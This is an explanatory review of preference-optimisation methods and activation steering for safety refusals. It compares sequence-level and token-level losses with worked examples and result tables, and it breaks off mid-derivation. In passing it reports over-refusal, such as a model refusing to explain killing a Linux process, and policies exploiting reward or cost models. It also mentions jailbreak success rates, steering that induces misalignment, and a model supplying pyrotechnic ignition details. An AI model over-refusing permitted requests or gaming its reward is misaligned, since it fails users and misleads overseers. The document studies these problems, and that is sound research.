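# Sequence-level and token-level preference optimisation for refining safety steering

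## Background on preference training and steering vectors

Preference optimisation methods train a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Activation steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead changes its behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Developers use both to make models refuse harmful requests, and since 2024 some researchers have combined them, using preference training to find or improve the steering vector. In *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe such a method, which optimises whole responses, and contrast it with training that works on single tokens. Judging whether that choice matters in practice requires some background from both fields.

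### How a model generates a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and on whatever it has written so far. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats the step until the model produces a token that marks the end. If x is the prompt and y is a response made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole response is a product:

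π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for "policy", the name in reinforcement learning for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. Since a product of many numbers below one soon becomes tiny, practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If a refusal has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole refusal is their product, 0.36. The logarithms of the token probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, and their sum, −1.02, is the logarithm of 0.36. A method can therefore raise the log-probability of a whole response only by changing the log-probabilities of its tokens, so "whole-response" and "token" training are more similar than they sound.

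### Preferences, rewards and the reference policy

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked preferred (y⁺) and the other rejected (y⁻). To learn from such pairs, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, its reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

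P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the chance, because it depends only on the gap.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which a small layer added to a language model turns its internal state at the last token into one number. Training then minimises −log σ(gap) over the collected pairs. A two-point gap in favour of the preferred response gives a loss of 0.13, while the same gap in favour of the rejected response gives a loss of 2.13. The finished model scores complete responses, not the individual tokens inside them.

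With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to train the policy for the highest reward. Pushed too far, this fails, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert describes the typical course: the reward keeps climbing while the real quality of the responses peaks and then declines, and among the symptoms in early chat models Lambert lists refusals of harmless requests. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy:

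maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and over responses that the current policy π generates. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over those same responses of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it becomes large when π gives high probability to responses that were very improbable under π_ref. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

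This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores a point higher, the best policy makes it 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, starts from the formula for this best policy.

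### Learning from sampled responses

REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm for raising the expected reward by trial and error. The model generates a response and the reward model scores it, usually with the penalty for leaving the reference policy already subtracted. The algorithm then takes away a baseline, such as the average reward of the batch. What remains is the advantage A, a measure of how much better the response did than expected. Finally, the algorithm changes the weights in the direction

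A × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where ∇ log π is the gradient, the change in the weights that raises a log-probability fastest. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The baseline cuts the noise in these updates without altering their average.

If two responses in a batch score 3 and 1, the baseline is 2 and the advantages are +1 and −1. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage as its weight, regardless of what the token contributed to the score. When a harmful answer opens with an innocent sentence, that sentence gets the same penalty as the instructions that follow it.

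Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch and ignores updates that would move a token's probability too far from its value under the policy that generated the batch. It also trains a second network to predict the remaining reward at each token, so each token has its own advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's limit on updates but drops the second network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In GRPO's usual form, all tokens in a response share the same advantage.

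### Activation steering

Inside the model, each token passes through a stack of layers. At every layer the model holds a vector of activations for that token, often thousands of numbers long. Steering adds a second vector to it:

h ← h + αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The weights stay as they were, and setting α to zero restores the original model.

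The most common way to compute v needs no training. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) computes a refusal vector by running the model on prompts that it refuses and prompts that it answers, recording the activation at the last token of each prompt, and subtracting the mean for the answered prompts from the mean for the refused ones. The result is called a difference-in-means vector.

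A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that two refused prompts have the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2), and that two answered prompts have (1, 2) and (3, 4), with mean (2, 3). Then v = (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1). A disguised harmful prompt that the model would have answered has the activation (2, 2). Adding v at strength 1 moves it to (5, 1), among the refused prompts. Adding v at strength 3 moves it to (11, −1), which is so far from any activation in either set that there is little reason to expect sensible text. Steering also affects harmless prompts. At strength 1, a harmless prompt at (2, 3) moves to (5, 2), the mean of the refused prompts.

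Real activations are much messier, but a single direction can be enough to steer refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports this for the refusals that safety training produces in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the Qwen model, several distinct directions gave comparable control. This leaves room to choose among them, because directions that block harmful answers equally well may differ in how much they damage the model's other behaviour.

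The developer still has to pick a layer and a strength. To choose the layer, they try steering at each candidate and keep the one with the strongest effect. Choosing the strength is harder. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model where steering adds an amount proportional to the strength, α, to each possible next token's score. As α grows, most tokens first gain probability and then lose it, and tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, so steering is most useful in a middle range. Beyond that range, the few tokens whose scores rise most per unit of α take nearly all the probability, whatever the prompt was. The paper's experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

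The useful range of α can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of steering that makes models misbehave, added difference-in-means vectors at layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B and tested the model on 313 harmful prompts. At strength 1, all 313 responses were coherent but only one was harmful, so the steering achieved almost nothing. At strength 3 only 63 responses were coherent, and at strength 5 only 4. These values of α do not carry over to other set-ups, because the effect also depends on the length of v and on how many layers it is added to.

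In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that stronger steering consistently made the output less coherent. Falls in knowledge or fluency scores did not predict this loss, so ordinary tests can miss it. A sounder practice is to set the acceptable coherence first and then choose the steering strength to match. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this by binary search. It tries the midpoint of the range 0 to 10, moves to the upper half if the text is more coherent than the target and to the lower half otherwise, and repeats.

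### Two measures of safety

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that yield a harmful response. Researchers often measure it on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. In a well-known case from 2023, which Lambert reproduces, a chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program) on the grounds that harming "any other living being" is wrong.

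Neither measure is enough on its own, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero and one that answers everything never over-refuses. Sheng and colleagues added the plain refusal vector to three models for comparison with their own method, and the steered models came close to refusing everything. They tested these models on seven kinds of jailbreak built on 100 harmful questions, as well as on harmless questions and school mathematics. The attack success rates below are 100% minus the defence success rates they report.

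| Model (without steering → with the plain refusal vector) | Attack success rate | Harmless questions answered | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52% → 0% | 92.4% → 4.0% | 81% → 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 79% → 0% | 97.2% → 71.6% | 96% → 1% |
| Gemma-2-9b-IT | 75% → 1% | 82.0% → 6.0% | 79% → 0% |

The plain vector looks like a near-perfect defence if ASR is the only measure. In the Qwen row, the steered model still answered most of the harmless questions but could no longer do arithmetic problems, which is why a test of over-refusal should be paired with a test of ordinary ability.

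The trade-off does not always hold, however. Sheng and colleagues' method, AlphaSteer, replaces the constant vector with a matrix that computes a separate shift for each prompt and is trained to keep that shift close to zero on harmless prompts. On the Llama model, it reduced the ASR to 8% while the model still answered 91.2% of the harmless questions.

### Why refine a computed vector

A difference-in-means vector records how a model's average activations differ between two sets of prompts. A developer may tune the layer and strength against real output, but the direction comes from the averages and isn't corrected if the steered model produces the wrong output. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of existing vectors in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, saying that extraction is based on how the model processes a prompt, "ignoring its actual generation".

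Cao and colleagues give the example of a vector meant to make Llama-2-7b-chat seek wealth. The method used to build it compares activations at the answer letter, "A" or "B", in multiple-choice questions. In one question, someone has found buried gold and asks whether to keep it secretly or tell the authorities. Cao and colleagues appended the letter for keeping the gold and added the wealth-seeking vector, but the model went on to advise honesty and integrity. The activation at the letter was therefore a poor guide to what the model wrote next. A single example cannot establish how common this problem is, and adding the vector at greater strength might have changed the answer. Wu and colleagues claim more broadly that vectors from contrasting prompts often fail to carry over to other contexts and kinds of attack, but they support this by citing Cao and colleagues.

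The remedy is to train v itself. The model's weights stay frozen, the steered model replaces the policy π in the formulas above, and gradient updates change only the few thousand numbers in v. This optimises v for its effect on the probability of actual responses, or on their reward. Training can change the vector's direction and length, but every prompt still receives the same vector, including harmless ones.

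## What makes an objective sequence-level or token-level

Training a steering vector requires a loss, and researchers disagree about which losses are "sequence-level" and which are "token-level". Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, write that DPO's objective "operates at the sentence level" and propose TDPO as the token-level alternative. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) also describes TDPO as working "at the token level rather than the sentence level". But Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write in *TokenRatio* that TDPO and a related method, TIS-DPO, "still fundamentally optimize a sequence-level Bradley–Terry preference model".

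Ordinary DPO has the same problem. Lambert counts it among the methods with "sequence-level objectives", but *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) has a heading containing the words "Token-Level DPO". *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses both labels, tracing DPO to "a sequence-level Bradley-Terry model" and then writing the same loss as "a token-level optimization objective". *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) also splits DPO's implied reward into token terms but still calls DPO sequence-level.

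None of these authors disputes the formula. They attach the label to different parts of it, so the parts need separating first.

### Six quantities that each have a level

A method for training on preferences or rewards can contain up to six quantities that a developer sets either per response or per token:

- The preference label. An annotator can mark one of two complete responses as better, or mark particular words as good or bad.
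- The reward. A reward model can give one score to the finished response or a score to each token.
- The log-probabilities that the loss compares. A loss can add up a response's log-probabilities and compare the totals, or it can handle each position separately.
- The importance ratio, which is the probability of some text under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO's limit on updates, called clipping, applies to each token's ratio separately. A developer can also compute and clip one ratio for the whole response.
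- The advantage. All tokens in a response can share one value, as in GRPO, or each can have its own, as in PPO.
- The penalty for leaving the reference policy. A method can charge it once for the response or at every token.

PPO mixes the two levels, because its reward is sequence-level but almost everything else about it is token-level. As Rafailov and colleagues described it in 2024, the reward model's score is applied only at the last token, while every token carries its own share of the penalty. They call it "an interesting contradiction" that the reward treats the response as a single action while the optimisation runs token by token.

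For some quantities the choice of level changes little. If the responses come from the current policy π, the divergence between two policies over whole responses equals the average, over those responses, of the divergences at each token added together:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ]

The dot stands for all possible next tokens. Per-token penalties of this kind add up to the whole-response penalty. This equality doesn't hold for responses from a fixed dataset, where a per-token penalty is a different objective.

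### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive their loss from the best-policy formula above, now with its normalising constant:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) adds up the numerator over every possible response, so that the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) directly. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different responses of ten tokens.

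The derivation gets round this by solving for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · [ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it's the same for both responses in a pair and drops out of the reward gap, which is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. What is left inside the brackets is the log-ratio of a response, which measures how far the policy has raised or lowered its log-probability since the start of training. The margin M is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one:

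M = [ log π(y⁺ | x) − log π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − [ log π(y⁻ | x) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x) ]

The modelled chance that the preferred response wins is then σ(βM), and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that chance, averaged over the dataset:

L = −log σ(βM)

The policy's log-ratios replace a reward model, and there is no separate penalty term. The reference policy appears in the margin, and β sets its influence.

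To see what this loss does to single tokens, take its gradient and write each response's log-probability as a sum. A training step moves the weights in the direction

β · σ(−βM) × [ Σₜ ∇ log π(y⁺ₜ | x, y⁺₁, …, y⁺ₜ₋₁) − Σₜ ∇ log π(y⁻ₜ | x, y⁻₁, …, y⁻ₜ₋₁) ]

The factor β · σ(−βM) is a single number for the whole pair. It multiplies the gradient of every token in the preferred response, and its negative multiplies the gradient of every token in the rejected one.

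Suppose the preferred response has four tokens with log-ratios of +0.9, −0.3, +0.1 and +0.1, which sum to +0.8. The rejected response has three tokens with log-ratios of −1.5, +0.2 and +0.1, which sum to −1.2. The margin is 0.8 − (−1.2) = 2.0. With β = 0.1, the factor is 0.1 × σ(−0.2) = 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. Each preferred token therefore gets a weight of +0.045 and each rejected token gets −0.045, including the rejected token that has already fallen by 1.5 and the two that have risen. The sum and all the weights would be the same if the four preferred tokens had log-ratios of +0.2 each.

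The weight varies between pairs and during training. In this set-up it starts at 0.05, because the margin is zero when the policy equals the reference. It falls to 0.012 once the margin reaches +20. For a pair with a margin of −20, which the policy ranks the wrong way round, it is 0.088. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

In this formula, DPO gives every token's gradient the same weight, but the gradients themselves differ. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible token a score, and the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability. At a weight of 0.045, a token with probability 0.1 gets a push of 0.0405 on its score, and a token with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.0045. Liu and colleagues write that DPO gives all tokens equal consideration, which is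 true of the weights but not of the gradients. Lambert is right that tokens receive different gradients, but he attributes the difference to how much each token contributed to the margin, when it comes from how probable each token currently is in its context.

DPO trains only on the part of each response starting from the first token that differs. If a refusal and a harmful answer both open with "I understand that you", those words have the same context in both responses, so their positive and negative terms cancel exactly. After the first differing token, the contexts differ, so the terms for a word that appears in both responses no longer cancel exactly.

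All of this holds when the developer trains a steering vector v instead of the weights. The gradients are then with respect to v, and the factor multiplying them stays the same.

### Whether DPO is token-level

A useful comparison is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses with the loss −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). The loss has one term per token, and no token's term depends on how well the model predicts the others, so deleting some terms would not change the gradients of the rest.

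DPO's loss doesn't split into separate terms for each token in this way, because the sigmoid acts on the total. In the example above, suppose the log-ratio of one token in the preferred response rises by 5. The margin goes from 2 to 7, and the weight on every token in both responses drops from 0.045 to 0.033. The label also applies to the pair of complete responses. DPO is therefore a sequence-level method by both label and margin, even though its margin is a sum over tokens. The log-probability of any response is such a sum, so if that made a method token-level, every method for training a language model would be token-level.

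The better argument for the token-level reading comes from *From r to Q*. Rafailov and colleagues start with a different picture, in which each token is a separate decision that earns its own reward rₜ. The rewards add up to the response's score, and annotators compare the totals. Let Vₜ be the value of the text so far, just before token t. It measures how much further reward, less the penalty for leaving the reference policy, the best policy can expect from that point on. The best policy then satisfies

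β · [ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ] = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

The left side is β times the token's log-ratio. The right side is the token's advantage, which is its own reward plus the change it causes in V, the value of continuing the response from that point. The word "Sure" at the start of an answer to a harmful request is harmless by itself, but if it makes a harmful continuation much more likely, V falls. The best policy would then give "Sure" a negative log-ratio.

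Summing this equation over a response makes the values cancel in pairs, leaving the total reward minus V₁, the value of the bare prompt. Both responses start from the same prompt, so V₁ cancels in the comparison as Z(x) did, and the result is again the DPO loss.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any set of token rewards that fits the assumed preference model, some policy has log-ratios that produce the same preferences. DPO can therefore represent a judgement about each token even though it compares whole responses. If training found the best policy exactly, that policy's log-ratios would be correct advantages.

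The labels still don't reveal which tokens earned the reward. The same paper shows that adding any function of the text so far to the reward at one step and subtracting it at the next changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. For example, a three-token response with token rewards of 0, 0 and 1 could instead have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, as long as other responses that share its opening get matching corrections at later tokens. No comparison of finished responses can distinguish these two sets of rewards. Even a perfectly trained policy would recover an advantage, which combines a token's own reward with the effect of what it makes likely later.

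Real training also falls short of the ideal because each pair constrains only one difference between two sums. In the worked example, very different token log-ratios gave the same loss. Any credit assignment must therefore come from patterns across many pairs. A phrase that appears mainly in rejected responses usually gets a negative weight, while the updates to words common in both kinds of response largely cancel out. Rafailov and colleagues accept that the training data determine how close the learned advantages come to the true ones.

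Their direct evidence is qualitative. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. For a post about a $38,000 job offer for an entry-level position, they changed a correct summary to mention an offer of "250k" and a "management position", then coloured each token by its log-ratio. The two errors stood out, and the other tokens kept similar values. They also searched for high-probability summaries with beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the best ones. Five beams raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, but more beams produced longer and worse summaries. The improvement fits the theory, but the experiment compared only DPO models with different values of β, and beam search might also have helped a model without preference training.

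The most important limit is that the token-level and sequence-level derivations end in the same loss. Developers will therefore run the same code and get the same model whichever account they believe. To change how training treats individual tokens, they would have to change the loss.

### TDPO adds a penalty at each token

Zeng and colleagues do change it. They had observed that, when DPO was applied to film reviews, the policy moved away from the reference much faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones, and they wanted to control that drift at each token.

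Zeng and colleagues begin with an objective for single tokens. It rewards the policy for choosing tokens with a high advantage given the text so far, and penalises it for diverging from the reference policy at that position. The optimal policy at each position has its own normalising constant. These constants depend on the text so far, so they differ between the two responses and don't cancel as Z(x) did. Zeng and colleagues remove them by writing each token's advantage as its log-ratio minus the average log-ratio of the tokens that the reference policy might have produced there.

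For example, if the vocabulary has two tokens, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5 while the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92. Their average under the reference is −0.22. Subtracting this average from each leaves +0.69 and −0.69. The size of the average, 0.22, is the "forward" Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is the reverse of the usual penalty. The forward divergence grows when the policy gives very little probability to tokens that are plausible under the reference, so limiting it helps to preserve variety.

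Let K⁺ and K⁻ be the sums of this divergence over the positions of the preferred and rejected responses. The first version of the method, TDPO₁, has the loss

L = −log σ( βM − β(K⁻ − K⁺) )

The loss still uses one sigmoid for the pair. In the worked example, with K⁻ = 3 and K⁺ = 1, the quantity inside the sigmoid is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and the weight shared by every token's log-probability gradient rises from 0.045 to 0.05. The loss also adds a second gradient, which acts on the whole next-token distribution at each position and holds down the divergence on the rejected response.

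On the preferred response, the same term pushes the divergence up. Zeng and colleagues considered this bad for stability, so their second version, TDPO₂, treats K⁺ as a fixed number that sends no gradient and multiplies the added term by a constant, which they set to 0.5 in most experiments. They compared the versions on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, again with Pythia 2.8B:

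| Method | Accuracy against preferred responses | Diversity (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.3% | 4.92 |

TDPO₁, the version that follows from the token-level derivation, made responses more varied but barely more accurate. The gain in accuracy came with TDPO₂, which makes practical adjustments to the penalty. These results are poor evidence that a token-level preference model helps, though they may be decent evidence that controlling the divergence does.

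Later comparisons are less favourable to TDPO. *TGDPO* (2025), which presents a competing method, reports that TDPO performed very close to DPO on three instruction-following benchmarks. The paper also points out that no token-level reward guides TDPO. Nguyen and colleagues found TDPO ahead of DPO on one model and behind it on another.

### TBPO compares tokens position by position

Nguyen and colleagues object that TDPO's preference model still concerns complete responses. They make the same objection to TIS-DPO, which gives each token its own weight but puts the weighted total through one sigmoid. They argue that such methods only redistribute a whole-response signal over the tokens and do not require the policy to choose well at each step.

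Their alternative is Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization, or TBPO. It assumes that a separate preference exists at every position t:

P(y⁺ₜ beats y⁻ₜ) = σ( S⁺ₜ − S⁻ₜ )

Here S⁺ₜ is the score of token t in the preferred response, given the text before it, and S⁻ₜ is the corresponding score in the rejected response. One variant, TBPO-Q, scores a token by the total reward expected if the reference policy generates the rest of the response. The other, TBPO-A, scores it by its advantage.

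From the second position on, the two tokens usually follow different text, which makes the comparison awkward. A token may look good only because the response was already going well. TBPO therefore includes a correction cₜ that depends on the two preceding texts and not on the tokens under comparison. TBPO-Q learns it with a small extra network, and TBPO-A estimates it from the divergence between the policy and the reference. Let d⁺ₜ and d⁻ₜ be the log-ratios of the two tokens. In the logistic case, which corresponds most closely to DPO, the loss up to a constant factor is

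L = −(1/T) Σₜ log σ( β(d⁺ₜ − d⁻ₜ + cₜ) )

where T is the length of the shorter response. Nguyen and colleagues actually use a more adjustable curve from the same family, but the structure is the same. DPO adds the log-ratios and then applies one sigmoid. TBPO applies a sigmoid at each position and then averages. In DPO a strong token can make up for a weak one elsewhere, while in TBPO each position has to do well by itself.

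With cₜ set to zero, the gaps at the three shared positions in the worked example are 0.9 − (−1.5) = 2.4, −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5, and 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The corresponding weights before averaging are 0.044, 0.051 and 0.050. The position where the policy has the order wrong gets the largest weight, which DPO can't do. However, the weights differ only slightly at β = 0.1.

The fourth token of the preferred response has no counterpart, so it gets no weight. This could matter a lot for safety training, where a refusal is often much shorter than the harmful answer it is paired with. If the refusal has 20 tokens and the harmful answer has 300, the loss covers only the harmful answer's first 20 tokens.

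TBPO's preference model is token-level in a way that TDPO's isn't, but it uses the same kind of data, in which annotators compared complete responses rather than individual tokens. Nguyen and colleagues deny that they simply copy the label to every position, citing their correction for differing contexts, but the loss still favours the preferred response's token at every position it covers. They also combine positions oddly, defining the chance that one partial response beats another as the product of the chances at each position. With two positions at 50% each, each response has a 25% chance of winning, and the remaining 50% goes to split results, which an annotator choosing between whole responses could never report.

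The results are nonetheless good. Nguyen and colleagues trained two models and averaged their scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| BPO | 58.3 | 65.7 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 |

BPO is the most informative comparison because it uses the same family of loss curves on whole responses. TBPO-Q scored 2.7 points higher than BPO on Mistral and 4.7 points higher on Llama. However, TBPO also averages over positions and ignores the end of the longer response, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token-level objective. On 200 prompts from the helpful and harmless dialogue dataset, two language-model judges preferred TBPO's responses most often after adjusting for length. These tests measure general ability and overall preference,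 but not attack success or over-refusal rates.

### Eight methods on the six quantities

The table below applies the six distinctions to the main methods. A dash means the method doesn't compute the quantity during training, and "implicit" means the quantity is contained in the log-ratios. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that computes one importance ratio for each response. SPO-VLM is Wu and colleagues' method for refining safety steering vectors. They call its training step "sequence-level preference optimization", which fits its whole-response rewards but doesn't show the level of the other quantities, so the table marks those as open.

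| Method | Preference label | Reward | Log-probabilities compared | Importance ratio and clipping | Advantage | Penalty for leaving the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | – | token | – | – | – |
| DPO | response | response (implicit) | response | – | – | response (implicit) |
| TDPO | response | response (implicit) | response | – | – | token, added to DPO's |
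| TBPO | response | token (implicit) | token | – | – | token (implicit) |
| PPO | response, through the reward model | response | – | token | token | token |
| GRPO | response, through the reward model | response | – | token | response | token |
| GSPO | response, through the reward model | response | – | response | response | – in its basic form |
| SPO-VLM | open | response | open | open | open | open |

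The label column's entries for PPO, GRPO and GSPO apply when the reward model is trained on preference pairs. When a program checks the answers instead, as is common in mathematics, there is no preference label.

Every preference label in the table applies to a whole response, so "token-level" in a method's name doesn't mean that anyone judged individual tokens. In TDPO the term refers to the penalty, and in TBPO it refers to the assumed preference model and the resulting comparison. Supervised fine-tuning is the only method whose loss is a sum of independent token terms, and it uses no preferences.

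The table also shows which experiments could isolate the effect of working at the sequence or token level. GRPO and GSPO differ mainly in the importance ratio, so comparing them with the same penalty tests that one choice. PPO and DPO differ in four columns and also in their training data. PPO trains on responses that the current model generates, while DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs. If PPO produces a safer model than DPO, either its per-token advantages or the fresh responses could be the reason.

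## Fixed preference pairs and scored new responses

Offline training uses a stored set of responses, usually preference pairs. On-policy training repeatedly generates responses with the current model, scores them with a reward model or another judge, and updates the model. The choice between them is independent of the level of optimisation, and all four combinations exist. People often confuse the two choices because the best-known offline method, DPO, compares whole responses, while the best-known on-policy method, PPO, works mostly on tokens. In the table below, "level" means the level at which a method compares log-probabilities or, in reinforcement learning, computes importance ratios.

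| | Response level | Token level |
|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | DPO | TBPO |
| New responses from the current model | Online DPO, GSPO | PPO |

Online DPO applies the ordinary DPO loss to pairs of responses that the current model generates and a judge compares. This works because, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out, DPO doesn't rely on how the samples were generated. PPO and ordinary DPO differ in both the source of their training data and the level at which they optimise, so isolating the effect of level requires comparing methods that use the same kind of data.

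*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) comes close to such a comparison. It trains a small add-on to a model on stored outputs from a safer version of that model. Token-level imitation of those outputs kept the text fluent but made it only slightly safer. Sequence-level DPO, with the original model's outputs as the rejected responses, improved safety but damaged the text. Imitation followed by DPO did well on both safety and fluency. However, the two methods differed in data as well as level, since only DPO learned from rejected responses.

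Large gains are also possible without new responses. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) introduces POET, which trains on stored pairs but puts more emphasis on the opening tokens. On 500 harmful instructions, a Mistral 7B model gave safe responses 82.1% of the time with POET, compared with 45.2% with DPO.

### What can judge a whole response

Both rows of the table need something that tells safe responses from unsafe ones, and each of the usual sources has a blind spot.

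A preference label shows only which of two responses a human annotator judged better, so one response is preferred even if both explain how to commit a crime. The label also depends on the question annotators answer. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that much of this research uses, they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and in many pairs the more helpful response is the unsafe one. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model with DPO on the helpfulness labels alone, and it responded safely to only 14.5% of the unsafe prompts in a standard test.

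A toxicity classifier scores text for insults, threats, hate and similar language. It takes little compute to run on new responses, and SPO-VLM takes part of its reward from an automated toxicity score. However, it is poor at detecting dangerous content in civil language. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example in which a user asks OpenAI's o3 model for the technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The request mentions no harmful purpose, and o3 supplied a full specification in the tone of an engineering manual. Yuan and colleagues didn't run a toxicity classifier on this answer, but it contains none of the language such a classifier detects, so it would probably get a good score. Training on that score would then make similar answers more likely.

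The gap is easy to overlook because toxicity and harmfulness often fall together. Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, trained Falcon 11B with offline preference losses on safety data and measured both. The share of responses that the classifier Llama Guard 3 rated safe rose from 57.64% to 99.90%, and average toxicity on adversarial prompts fell from over 0.6 to below 0.07. These averages give little information about polite but dangerous answers.

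A harmfulness judge, such as Llama Guard, is a language model that rates a response by its content, often against a list of forbidden categories. It can catch the pyrotechnics answer if the list covers it, but the result depends heavily on the rubric and the threshold. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scored the same models in two ways. A keyword check, which counts an attack as successful when the response contains no stock refusal phrase, gave one Mistral 7B model an attack success rate of 89%. GPT-4o, which rated harm from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success, gave it 3%. The average GPT-4o rating was 1.15, so the high cut-off doesn't explain the gap. Most of the responses were apparently harmless but lacked the expected phrases, so a reward based on keywords would have taught the model to recite refusals.

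Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, keeps harm out of the reward altogether. As Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) explain in the first version of *SafeDPO*, it trains a reward model on helpfulness preferences and a separate cost model on harmlessness preferences and safe/unsafe labels. A cost c above zero means that the response is unsafe. The policy then has to solve

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ Ĉ

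where Ĉ is the highest average cost that the developer accepts. Safe RLHF enforces the limit by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward. The multiplier λ goes up while the average cost is too high and down when it is below the limit. A variant of PPO called PPO-λ does the training.

With a separate cost model, a developer doesn't have to decide in advance how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of harm. But the limit applies to the average cost, so if Ĉ is zero, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one dangerous response with a cost of +9 satisfy it exactly. The cost model can also make mistakes, which the policy may learn to exploit.

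### Better pairs and new responses

Stored pairs have a further weakness, which Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show with a model that has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The dataset consists of one pair, in which the first response beats the second. If the trained policy gives these two responses the probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

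L = log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

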